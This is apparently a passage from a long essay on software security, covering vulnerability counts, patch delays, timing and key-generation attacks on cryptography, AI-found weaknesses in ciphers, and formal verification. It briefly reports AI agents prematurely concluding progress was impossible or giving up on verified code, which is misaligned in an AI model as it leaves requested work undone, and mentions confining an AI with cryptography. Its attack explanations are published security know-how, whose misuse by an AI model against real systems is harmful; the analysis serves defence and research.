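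A better test would be to run successive models on an unchanged copy of Firefox 150 and see whether the number of new flaws falls toward zero. Counts from later releases would be harder to interpret unless Mozilla separated old flaws from those in new code. A single evaluation gives only the first count. The next model may still find many flaws, since a newer tool did so in radare2 after developers had fixed everything an earlier one found.

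Developers also add flaws as they write new code. Suppose they add 100 a year, and searchers together remove a tenth of the existing flaws each year. The total settles at 1,000, where removals balance additions. If better tools remove half of the flaws each year, it settles at 200. If AI then helps developers write five times as much code of the same quality, the total climbs back to 1,000. Mozilla raises a version of this problem in a footnote, warning that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, so that bugs get harder to find as fast as the tools improve.

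Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. This is compatible with Schneier's 2014 view that flaws were plentiful, because a large number of flaws matters less if defenders repair the ones attackers are most likely to find.

A reader commenting on Schneier's post counted only three bugs credited to Claude in the release notes for Firefox 150. This may reflect how Mozilla groups and credits its fixes, since a count can depend heavily on what is treated as one bug.

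### What 100,000 published flaws measure

The same caution applies to industry-wide totals. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that public disclosures of vulnerabilities in 2026 had passed 100,000 by November 13, over twice the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update.

The number of published flaws depends on how many exist, but also on how many people search, how good their tools are, how many programs they examine and what they consider worth publishing, so these numbers do not measure density. If programs contained the same flaws as in 2025 and people searched twice as effectively, publications would double while the number of undiscovered flaws fell. The total does rule out a very small supply. Apart from those that developers added during 2026, the tens of thousands of flaws in the total must already have been in the world's software, unpublished,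 when the year began.

A falling count would be just as ambiguous. Hendrix and Faler cite a November 9 report in The Register that Torvalds saw signs that the surge of AI-prompted patches had peaked. Linux developers may have fixed most of the flaws that current models can find, people may have lost interest, or the new rules may have discouraged duplicates. If the first explanation is right, a stronger model could start another surge. That same month, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, predicted that a "vulnerability tsunami" was still a few months away.

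To estimate the density of flaws, researchers would need to know how much searching produced the reports. If the same model, with the same budget, found 100 flaws in a program in June and ten in the repaired version in December, that would be good evidence that fewer flaws remained that the model could find. Annual totals cannot provide such evidence because they combine results from thousands of programs and tools.

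### From a published patch to a repaired machine

A flaw fixed in the source code remains on each machine that runs the program until someone installs the new version, and Herr and colleagues note that users and organizations often wait months or longer to do so. Spring points out that attackers can meanwhile compare the old and new versions to work out what the patch repaired. A patch can therefore increase the danger for anyone who has not installed it.

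For this reason faster discovery can leave an organization worse off for a while. Suppose a hospital can test and install 50 patches a month, and its suppliers issue 40. If faster discovery raises that to 80, the hospital's machines accumulate 30 known, unpatched flaws every month, even though the number of undiscovered flaws is falling. Suppliers often bundle many repairs into one update, which reduces the work of installing them, but the hospital still has to check that the update doesn't break anything.

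Organizations have reasons to hesitate before patching. Spring lists labor and downtime costs and the risk that the change itself does damage, as when an update made machines unusable by flagging essential Windows files as malware. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos found. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week, and press reports suggested that hurried patching was partly to blame.

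Some machines will never receive a patch. Ablon and Bogart call a vulnerability "immortal" if it is in a product that the vendor no longer maintains. They also describe flaws that developers removed by accident while rewriting code, without recognizing them as security problems. Because nobody has announced these flaws, people who run older versions have no warning that they need to upgrade.

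## Getting around cryptography without solving its hard problems

Cryptographers put a hard problem between the attacker and the data. For decades, attackers have mostly avoided that problem by attacking the code that handles the key, the machine that runs the code, or a mistake in how the key was generated. In 2026, AI systems also began to weaken some of the problems themselves.

### What a security proof promises

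Cryptographers often publish a security proof with a new scheme. The proof is usually a reduction, which turns any successful attack on the scheme into a method for solving a well-studied mathematical problem. Suppose an attacker could correctly guess whether an encrypted answer was "yes" or "no" noticeably more than half the time. An algorithm could then use this attacker as a subroutine to solve the problem with a comparable amount of work. So if the problem is too hard for anyone to solve, no such attacker exists.

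A security proof applies within a model, which lists what the attacker can see and do. A common model lets attackers request the encryption or decryption of any message except the one they are trying to read. It leaves out how long the computer takes and what else is in its memory, and it assumes that keys are perfectly random. A correct proof in this model therefore doesn't cover a machine that leaks secrets through its timing or generates predictable keys.

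The problem also has to be hard on average, which NP-hardness does not guarantee. A key generator picks an instance at random, and the user has to rely on that one. If one instance in a thousand were easy, one user in a thousand would have no protection, however hard the others were.

Nobody has proved that any problem used in public-key cryptography is hard on average, so cryptographers have to assume it. According to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), RSA, a public-key system from the 1970s, probably depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors, which mathematicians have studied for about 350 years. However, there might be a way to break RSA without factoring.

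### Guessing a secret one byte at a time

Suppose a server obeys a command only if it comes with the right 16-byte secret. There are $256^{16} = 2^{128}$ possible secrets, far too many to try. The server checks each guess like this:

```
for i = 0 to 15:
    if guess[i] != secret[i]:
        return "no"
return "yes"
```

The loop stops at the first wrong byte, so the server takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first byte is correct. An attacker who can measure this tries all 256 values of the first byte, keeps the one with the slowest reply, and moves on to the second byte. Finding all 16 bytes takes at most $16 \times 256 = 4{,}096$ guesses. In 2007 hobbyists used this kind of timing attack to get past a 16-byte check in the Xbox 360 game console. A fuzzer with coverage feedback solves a four-byte check the same way, using branch counters instead of a clock.

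Real timings are noisy, so the attacker has to repeat each guess and average the results. The number of repetitions grows with the square of the ratio of the noise to the difference being measured. If one pass through the loop takes a nanosecond and timings vary by 100 nanoseconds, each guess needs on the order of 10,000 repetitions. The whole attack then takes about 41 million requests, or 11 hours at a thousand a second. If network delays vary by 10 microseconds, the same attack takes about 13 years, so a real leak can be useless to a distant attacker.

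*Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Paul Kocher, 1996) showed that timing could also reveal the keys of public-key systems. RSA decrypts a message by raising a number to a secret power. A simple program goes through the bits of the secret exponent, squaring its running result at each bit and multiplying by the original number if the bit is 1. The time for each multiplication varies slightly with the numbers involved. On a 120 MHz Pentium, Kocher measured an average of about 1,168 microseconds per multiplication, with a standard deviation of about 12.

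An attacker who already knows the first few bits can repeat the calculation up to that point for many known messages. For each message, they predict how long the next multiplication would take if the next bit were 1, and subtract this from the total time they measured. Suppose the measured times include *m* multiplications not yet accounted for, each with variance $\sigma^2$. If the bit is 1, the subtraction removes a real source of variation and leaves a variance of about $(m-1)\sigma^2$. If it is 0, the subtraction adds unrelated variation, and the variance rises to about $(m+1)\sigma^2$. The attacker learns the bit by checking whether the variance fell or rose, then moves on to the next. The effort grows only polynomially with the length of the key, and the attack works without any factoring.

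In *Remote Timing Attacks Are Practical* (2003), David Brumley, who later helped develop Mayhem, and Dan Boneh used a timing attack to extract a 1,024-bit RSA key from a web server that used OpenSSL. The attack ran over a local network and took about two hours and roughly a million queries. Many people had thought such attacks worked only on slow devices such as smart cards.

### Constant-time code

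The server can avoid the leak by comparing all 16 bytes every time:

```
difference = 0
for i = 0 to 15:
    difference = difference OR (guess[i] XOR secret[i])
return (difference == 0)
```

XOR gives zero only when two bytes are equal, and OR preserves any difference found so far. The program does the same work wherever the first wrong byte is. Code of this kind is called constant-time, although its running time may still vary for reasons unrelated to the secret. Programmers writing constant-time code avoid branching on secret data and reading memory at addresses that depend on the secret. They also avoid instructions, such as division on some processors, that take longer for some numbers than others.

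Constant-time code largely stops attacks like Kocher's, provided that the compiler and the processor preserve what the programmer wrote. This protection has failed in post-quantum software. ML-KEM, the new US standard for agreeing on a secret key, is based on a scheme called Kyber. *KyberSlash* (2024), by Daniel J. Bernstein and colleagues, describes two places where Kyber's official reference code divided a number derived from the secret by 3,329. On a Raspberry Pi 2, a small hobby computer, they recovered secret keys within minutes by timing one division and within a few hours by timing the other. Developers quickly patched the affected libraries.

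In another part of the same code, the source contained no branches that depended on the secret. In 2024 Antoon Purnal of the company PQShield found that some versions of the Clang compiler added one during optimization, which a review of the source code alone would not have revealed. Purnal used the resulting leak to recover a key for the smallest version of ML-KEM in about ten minutes.

The processor can also cause constant-time code to leak secrets. Modern processors adjust their speed to their power consumption, which depends on the data they handle. In *Hertzbleed* (2022), Yingchen Wang and colleagues used this to extract keys over a network from two constant-time implementations of SIKE, then a candidate for a post-quantum standard. The attacks took 36 and 89 hours. An attacker with physical access to the device may also be able to measure its power use or radio emissions directly, which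 constant-time code alone does not prevent.

### Stolen keys and guessable keys

Heartbleed gave attackers a more direct way to get a key, because each reply from a vulnerable server could contain up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory. At first, the web company Cloudflare doubted that this could expose a private key. In April 2014 it put a vulnerable server online and challenged the public to steal its key. Two people did so the same day, one with at least 2.5 million requests and the other with about 100,000.

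Anyone who knows either of an RSA server's two secret primes can calculate its private key, because the product of the primes is part of the public key. To test whether a string of bytes from memory is one of the primes, an attacker only has to check whether it divides the product evenly. The attackers could therefore search a few gigabytes of data instead of factoring that product. Factoring an 829-bit RSA number in 2020 took researchers about 2,700 years of processor time, and web servers typically use 2,048-bit numbers.

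Keys can also come from a much smaller set than their length allows. In September 2006, a maintainer of OpenSSL for the Debian version of Linux removed some code because an analysis tool had warned that it used memory the program had never set. That use was harmless, but one of the removed lines supplied nearly all the randomness for new keys. After the change, only a process number varied, and it had at most 32,768 possible values. Debian could therefore produce only about 32,768 different keys for each combination of computer type, key type and key length, so an attacker could generate them all in advance.

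Luciano Bello discovered the mistake in May 2008. Scott Yilek and colleagues then scanned more than 50,000 web servers every day for *When Private Keys Are Public* (2009). They found 751 with weak keys. Of the servers that were vulnerable four days after the announcement, 30% were still vulnerable almost six months later. Owners had to install the corrected software and also replace the keys made with the faulty version.

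A faulty recipe can weaken keys even when the random numbers are good. The chip maker Infineon supplied a library that generated RSA keys on chips for identity cards, passports and computers. To find primes quickly on slow chips, the library considered only numbers of the form

$$p = kM + (65537^a \bmod M),$$

where *M* is the product of many small primes, such as $2 \times 3 \times 5 \times 7 \times 11$ and so on, and *k* and *a* are random. No number of this form is divisible by any of those small primes, which saves the chip a lot of testing. But the formula also leaves a pattern. An ordinary large prime can leave any remainder from 1 to 10 when divided by 11, but Infineon's always left 1 or 10.

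Matus Nemec and colleagues described the flaw, known as ROCA, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017). There were still too many possible primes to try them all, so they adapted a method for factoring a number when part of one factor is already known. At worst, factoring a 1,024-bit key takes less than three months on one processor core, and a 2,048-bit key less than 100 years. The work is easy to divide, so a thousand cores could break a 2,048-bit key in about five weeks. They estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices, some of which had passed official security certification. Estonia had to update or replace about 750,000 identity cards.

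RSA relies on the assumption that products of properly random primes are hard to factor, but Debian's and Infineon's mistakes produced keys from a different distribution. An attacker could exploit these keys with only the public key and without any general advance in factoring. Constant-time code would not have helped.

### Flaws in cryptographic libraries

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often each kind occurs. *Why Does Cryptographic Software Fail?* (2014), by David Lazar and colleagues, examined 269 published vulnerabilities involving cryptography. Only 17% were in cryptographic libraries, and the rest were in applications that misused them. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), by Jenny Blessing and colleagues, classified 37.2% of the vulnerabilities in eight widely used libraries as memory errors and 27.2% as cryptographic. Both surveys cover only published software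 flaws, so they cannot show how often a government has secretly broken a cipher.

Language models can find such flaws too. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview found weaknesses in the most popular cryptographic libraries. The flaws were in code for TLS (which protects web traffic), SSH (used to log in to remote machines) and AES-GCM (a common way to encrypt data and detect tampering). Some would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt communications. All of them were programming mistakes, and the underlying algorithms were sound.

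Carlini and colleagues could describe only the one serious flaw that had just become public, which let an attacker bypass certificate authentication. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party, such as a bank. Forging the signature would require solving a hard problem, but a program that skips part of the check may accept an impostor anyway. Apple had a similar problem in 2014, when a duplicated line of code made its software skip a signature check during a secure connection.

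Carlini and colleagues did not say how many flaws they found in these libraries. Still, a model can evidently search this code for mistakes much as it searches a video library, and each mistake it finds may let an attacker bypass the hard problem.

### AI attacks on the mathematics

Three months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported attacks by the same model on the algorithms themselves. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a post-quantum standard and that nobody had yet deployed. HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers already knew that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would help an attacker, but not whether anyone could find one. Mythos Preview found one and used it to speed up the search for the key.

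For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but their keys would have to be twice as long to provide the security their designers intended. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in lattice cryptography.

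The other attack was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher that encrypts and decrypts with the same key. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how large its security margin is. Mythos Preview made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The faster attack still requires the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choice, so it has no practical use even against the weakened cipher. At first the model kept concluding that further progress was impossible, and a researcher had to tell it several times to look for something new.

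The model produced the AES attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it worked. Matthew Green, in Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains why the HAWK attack was easier to check. When a full attack runs in a few hours, anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. The attack is a witness in the same sense as an input that crashes a program. A theoretical speedup requires a proof, and even when a computer checks the proof, an expert has to confirm that it proves the right statement.

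People have broken new schemes late in the process before. In 2022, a mathematical attack that takes about an hour on a laptop broke SIKE, the scheme whose constant-time code the Hertzbleed team attacked. In 2026, an AI system became able to find attacks like these for the price of a few months of an expert's time. Anthropic expects models to soon find weaknesses in many less-studied ciphers.

### Structured lattices

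The post-quantum standards already in use rest on a different lattice problem from HAWK's. In its basic form, the attacker sees many equations such as

$$a_1 s_1 + a_2 s_2 + \dots + a_m s_m + e = b \pmod q,$$

with known numbers *a* and *b*, and has to find the secret numbers *s*. Each equation also contains a small unknown error *e*. Without the errors, anyone could solve the equations by the elimination method taught in school. With them, each elimination step combines errors from several equations, and after enough steps the errors hide the answer.

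ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the corresponding standard for signatures, use structured versions of this problem to save time. The middle version of ML-KEM has 768 secret numbers, so an unstructured table of coefficients would need $768 \times 768$, or 589,824, independent entries. ML-KEM instead builds the table from nine blocks, each determined by 256 numbers, so it needs only 2,304. Cryptographers have long worried that attackers could exploit this regularity.

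On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an internal version of Claude. One describes a new quantum attack on structured lattices and the other three support the security of lattice cryptography, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. A panel of cryptographers had received the results two weeks earlier and published an evaluation the same day, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). (CIRG is the Cryptography Incident Review Group.) Ignoring less important factors, they give the attack's running time as

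$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n},$$

where *n* is the size of each block and *k* is the number of blocks along one side of the table. For fixed *k* this is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential function. To see the difference, suppose the exponent were simply $\log_2 n$. The attack would take $2^{64}$ steps for $n = 256$ and $2^{81}$ for $n = 512$. An exponential attack that took $2^{n/2}$ steps would go from $2^{128}$ to $2^{256}$.

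The real exponent is much larger. CIRG estimates that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of ML-KEM. For comparison, the observable universe contains about $2^{266}$ atoms. The older attacks are also impractical, but they require far less computation than this one. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also reach higher security levels by increasing *k* while keeping *n* at 256, so growth in *k* matters more for them than growth in *n*.

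The result is still a warning about structured lattices. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignored the structure. There is now a proof that the structure makes the problem easier for a quantum computer when the blocks are extremely large. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, though not necessarily in a way that makes the standards easier to break.

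NIST, the US agency that issues the standards, had also assessed the results and "remains confident" in the standards (NIST, 2026). It gave no technical reasons, so CIRG's cost estimate is the better evidence. Anthropic also told the panel that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattice systems. As in fuzzing, a failure to find anything is hard to interpret. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they spent on each.

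### The undisclosed weaknesses

Two days after the lattice papers came out, three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not see an "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the announcement referred to their findings and that these were unrelated to the lattice papers. They have restricted access to the findings and do not plan to publish their methods.

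Neither the companies nor the government named the affected algorithms. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that the people who know the details have apparently promised to keep them secret. Outsiders have had to work from the wording of the NSA's guidance.

Most of them suspect elliptic curves. Here, the attacker knows a starting point on a curve and the result of adding it to itself a secret number of times, and must find that number. For a typical 256-bit curve, the best published method for ordinary computers takes about $\sqrt{2^{256}} = 2^{128}$ steps. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the guidance tells operators to look for curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. The guidance accepts P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA where a post-quantum replacement is not yet possible. Valsorda infers that 256-bit curves, which protect much of the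 web's traffic, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought." SMBlog reaches a similar conclusion and suggests that AI has made no progress on factoring.

The list of algorithms is weaker evidence than it first appears because it may partly repeat old policy. The guidance is for operators to look for everything that the NSA's two existing sets of rules do not approve, and the agency had recommended P-384 for years. But the urgency is new, and so is the NSA's willingness to accept a hybrid that combines ML-KEM with a 256-bit curve, which it had previously advised against. An attacker has to break both parts of a hybrid to recover the shared key from recorded traffic, so a weak curve does no harm as long as ML-KEM is secure.

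A more specific rumor is that a new algorithm needs about $2^{N/3}$ steps for an *N*-bit curve instead of $2^{N/2}$. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, calculates that a 256-bit curve would then have about 85 bits of security instead of 128, and P-384 would have 128. A billion machines, each performing a billion steps a second, would break the 256-bit curve in a little over a year instead of ten trillion years. Cook estimates that the energy would cost around $100 million, with a range from $10 million to $1 billion. The rumor's close fit with the NSA's guidance does little to confirm it, because people may have worked the rumor out from that guidance.

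This table shows the public position on December 5, 2026:

| System | Main use | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| AES, all ten or more rounds | Encrypting data with a shared key | No practical attack published |
| RSA, 3,072 bits or more | Signatures and older key exchange | None newly reported, but a large quantum computer would break it |
| 256-bit elliptic curves | Key exchange and signatures | Probably the subject of the secret findings, and a large quantum computer would break them |
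| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Post-quantum key exchange and signatures | A quantum attack that costs far more than older attacks |
| HAWK | None yet | Keys must be twice as long for the intended security |

If Cook's estimate is roughly right, breaking a 256-bit curve would still be an expensive way into a computer. A hundred million dollars would pay for 5,000 searches like the one that found several dozen flaws and other issues in OpenBSD. Valsorda wants the curves replaced very quickly, but allows that flaws that let strangers run code on a machine may still matter more.

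An attack on the mathematics, however, leaves no trace on the victim's machine and works on old recordings. Patching a memory error stops its future use, but somebody who stored encrypted traffic in 2020 can decrypt it whenever the mathematical problem protecting it becomes solvable. The NSA, which according to SMBlog has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, may therefore need to worry about an attack that few others have reason to fear.

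Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. Replacing cryptography in a hurry is also risky. When only the lattice papers were public, Ryan advised people who already used the post-quantum standards to do nothing, because a mistake made in rushing to change keys or ciphers was more likely to expose their data than the new attack. The move also puts much fairly new code into service, and KyberSlash showed that even the official reference code for a post-quantum scheme can leak its keys.

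### What well-implemented cryptography still blocks

Timing attacks and Heartbleed required a running machine that responded to the attacker, and Debian's and Infineon's keys could be broken because faulty software generated them. Someone who copies properly encrypted data from a cable or a stolen disk has no machine to probe and no pattern in the key to exploit. They have to solve the hard problem or get the key somewhere else. So cryptography is good at stopping anyone from reading millions of people's traffic just by tapping a network.

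Digital signatures provide similar protection against tampering. If a company signs its software updates with a key kept on an offline device, an intruder who controls every network between the company and its customers can delay an update but cannot alter it unnoticed. To install malicious code through an update, the intruder has to compromise the company, the signing process or the program that checks the signature.

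Encryption stops protecting data when a program has to use it, because the machine that decrypts the data must hold the key. Under the proposal to confine an AI with hard problems, a cipher can therefore protect keys and files that the AI cannot reach, but not the machines that use them if those machines have flaws the AI can exploit. Human error can also let an attacker in, and *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) cites IBM as saying that it causes most data breaches.

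In 2016 the FBI wanted to read the phone of a man who had carried out a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The phone's encryption was too strong to attack directly. Its four-digit passcode had only 10,000 possible values, but the phone slowed down repeated guesses and might erase its data after ten wrong ones. The FBI bought a tool from outside hackers that got around these limits. Senator Dianne Feinstein later said it cost $900,000. The tool worked on only a few models, and the FBI needed physical possession of the phone to use it.

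## Programs proved free of whole classes of flaws

Rice's theorem shows that no tool can correctly decide for every program whether it is safe, but a defender only needs to prove one program safe. The defender can write the program and its proof together, and rewrite any part that is hard to prove safe. A simple tool can then check the proof.

### A short program and its proof

This program answers the kind of message that caused Heartbleed. It receives some bytes and a number that the sender gives as their length, and copies bytes into a reply:

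```
reply(message, stated):
    n = the smaller of stated and length(message)
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        out[i] = message[i]
        i = i + 1
    return out
```

A specification is a precise statement of what a program should do. Here it could be that, for every message and every stated length of zero or more, the program reads only bytes that belong to the message and returns the first *n* of them. (Assume that *out* has room for *n* bytes.)

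Nobody can test every message, so the proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after each pass through the loop. One invariant that works is that *i* is at most *n*, *n* is at most the length of the message, and the first *i* bytes of *out* match the first *i* bytes of the message.

Before the first pass *i* is 0, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds at the start of some pass. The loop runs only if *i* is less than *n*, so *i* is also less than the length of the message, and the read stays inside the message. After the copy, one more byte matches and *i* has grown by one, to at most *n*, so the invariant holds again. Each pass brings *i* closer to *n*, so the loop eventually stops with *i* equal to *n*, and the first *n* bytes match. The proof covers messages of every length.

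If the programmer forgets the comparison and sets *n* to the stated length, the proof fails, because nobody can show that *n* is at most the length of the message. This is essentially the Heartbleed mistake, and the failed proof reveals it even if nobody thinks of a message that triggers it.

For real software, people write such proofs in a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. A small program called the proof checker confirms every step. Lean's creator, de Moura, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a checker needs only a few thousand lines of code, and that users then don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, even if it was an AI. A proof of safety, like a witness for a flaw, may be very hard to find, but a machine can check it quickly.

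### lean-zip

de Moura describes an experiment in which Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library written in C, into Lean with minimal human guidance. The result, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved theorems about it. The main one covers any data *x* smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level *k*:

$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(x, k)) = x.$$

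Claude chose the one-gigabyte limit because it was enough to complete the proof. A later version, shown in slides from Lean (2026), instead lets the caller set a limit on output size.

The theorem would also hold for two functions that returned their input unchanged, so evidence that lean-zip compresses data in the zlib format has to come from elsewhere, such as the tests. And the theorem covers only data that the library compressed itself, but an attacker can supply any file.

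*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip with a Claude agent. The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up if it learned the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with AddressSanitizer and similar detectors, for a total of 105,823,818 runs. It also wrote 48 test files based on past zlib flaws.

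The agent found no memory error in lean-zip's own code. Fuzzing alone would be weak evidence that there are none, since 105 million independent runs without a failure only show that the chance of failure per input is probably below about three in 100 million. Stronger evidence is that Lean, like Java and Python, normally prevents a program from reading outside an array, even without proofs. Even the unverified part of lean-zip contained no memory error of its own, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the proofs from that of the language.

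The agent did find a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that handles memory and files for every Lean program. To make room for *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24. It stored this sum in 64 bits, so for the largest possible *n*, $2^{64}-1$, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes and could write a whole file into them. Proofs about Lean programs assume that the runtime works correctly, so no theorem about lean-zip could have exposed this error. The release notes for Lean (2026) record a fix on April 14.

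The remaining flaw was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. An archive records the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop. Nobody had proved any theorem about this part. A proof of memory safety would not have ruled out the flaw, because stopping with an error is memory-safe. The specification would have had to limit how much memory the program may request.

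### seL4 and CompCert

People proved much more demanding software correct long before AI could help. seL4 is a microkernel, a minimal operating system core that leaves jobs such as device drivers to ordinary programs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe how they proved that a detailed design can do only what a short specification of each operation allows, and that the C code can do only what the design allows. They could then use the short specification to prove, for example, that a program cannot change data it has no permission to change, and the result carried over to the C code. A later proof connected the C code to the compiled program.

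Building the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20, including nine spent on general tools. The proof was finished in 2009 and had 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates this as 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines, leaving out the code that starts the machine. It also left out the assembly code.

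Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before the team began verifying it in earnest. The proof exposed another 144, many of them simple typing mistakes. But the proof also made the kernel harder to change. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code but broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took about a person-year.

CompCert is a compiler that translates C into machine code. Its proof shows that the translated program behaves as the original C program should. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) estimates the work at about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq.

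Csmith tests compilers by generating random C programs. Its developers compiled each program with several compilers, including CompCert, ran the results and compared the output. By 2011 they had reported 325 bugs in 11 compilers. In CompCert they found six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, which its proof did not yet cover. One made a compiled program evaluate −1 as greater than a number that could only be 0 or 1. CompCert also produced PowerPC instructions with numbers too large for the 16 bits available, because its formal description of the processor omitted that limit. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected these instructions.

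Csmith found bugs in the optimizing stages of every other compiler tested but none in CompCert's, which its proof covered. CompCert's main developer responded to reports of bugs elsewhere in CompCert partly by extending the proof to more of the front end. About six processor-years of testing then found no case where the development version generated wrong code. Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, later ran two more batches of a million programs each and again found no errors in CompCert. With their optimizers turned off, GCC and Clang did almost as well, making one error between them, so CompCert's proof helps mainly with optimized code.

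### What AI has done to the cost of proofs

In 2025, AI could write proofs but didn't clearly save any work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an expert using Claude Code to formalize an old research paper in Lean. Claude completed many complex steps, but the expert thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. The most damaging mistakes were wrong definitions, because the proof checker couldn't detect them and Claude built further work on them.

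A year later, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) of MIT directed Claude agents that proved a whole operating system kernel correct. The kernel, xv6, is a small Unix-like system for teaching, and its programmers had not designed it for verification. One of the theorems also covers a few of its ordinary programs. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can output only those words or one of a stated list of errors. This holds however the eight processor cores interleave their work, and even after a power failure.

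| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Human work on the proof | About 20 person-years | Two people over 102 days |
| Bugs exposed by the proof | 144 in the C code | 11 |

Two people worked on the proof for 102 days, which is at most about 0.6 person-years and roughly a thirtieth of the human work that seL4's proof took. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, though the computing behind them probably cost more. The researchers also rented several large machines. They typed 6,058 instructions, half of them no longer than 13 words.

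The two proofs establish different things. The xv6 proof covers the start-up code, the assembly code and several processors working at once, which seL4's original proof did not. But it doesn't show that one program cannot learn another's secrets, as a later seL4 proof does. The xv6 researchers are leading experts who designed the overall approach and could build on 17 years of improvements in tools. A team without that experience might need much longer.

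Changing proved code also takes less work than it used to. The xv6 proof is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so even a small edit breaks many steps. The researchers updated the kernel 26 times. In the median case, the agents repaired the proof in 35 minutes after two instructions, and the slowest repair took about 12 hours. Most of these edits were smaller than the seL4 change that took a person-year, so the comparison is rough.

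Other teams report similar progress. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, spent four person-weeks on a proof in July 2025 and estimates that the same proof would now take less than one. Syme (2026) reports in *Lean Squad* that agents working with almost no human involvement proved over 1,200 theorems about three existing codebases and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The number of theorems is a poor measure of progress by itself, since many true theorems about a program can be unimportant.

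### Wrong specifications, wrong models and faulty checkers

As proofs take less work to produce, a larger share of the remaining risk lies in their assumptions. Category Labs proved that any transaction Monad accepted would be able to pay its fee. But the proof was about a mathematical model, and the C++ code differed from it. A feature developed at the same time had changed how the program read account balances, and the code for checking fees did not allow for the change. A machine on the test network crashed when a transaction could not pay its fee. The company fixed the bug before launch and later proved that the C++ function matched the model.

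In repeated trials, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to find this bug from the code and an informal design document. It found the bug when the company supplied a formal specification of the function and asked for an input that violated it. In Anthropic's test on logic bugs, code review also found far more of them when the model was given the rule that the code broke. So a precise specification can help find flaws even if nobody completes the proof. Category Labs also found that agents sometimes spent days trying to prove a false statement, but found a counterexample immediately when asked for one.

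Someone still has to check that the specification is correct. The xv6 theorem about typed commands depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines that describe the processor. If any of these lines is wrong, the theorem could be true but fail to establish the intended property.

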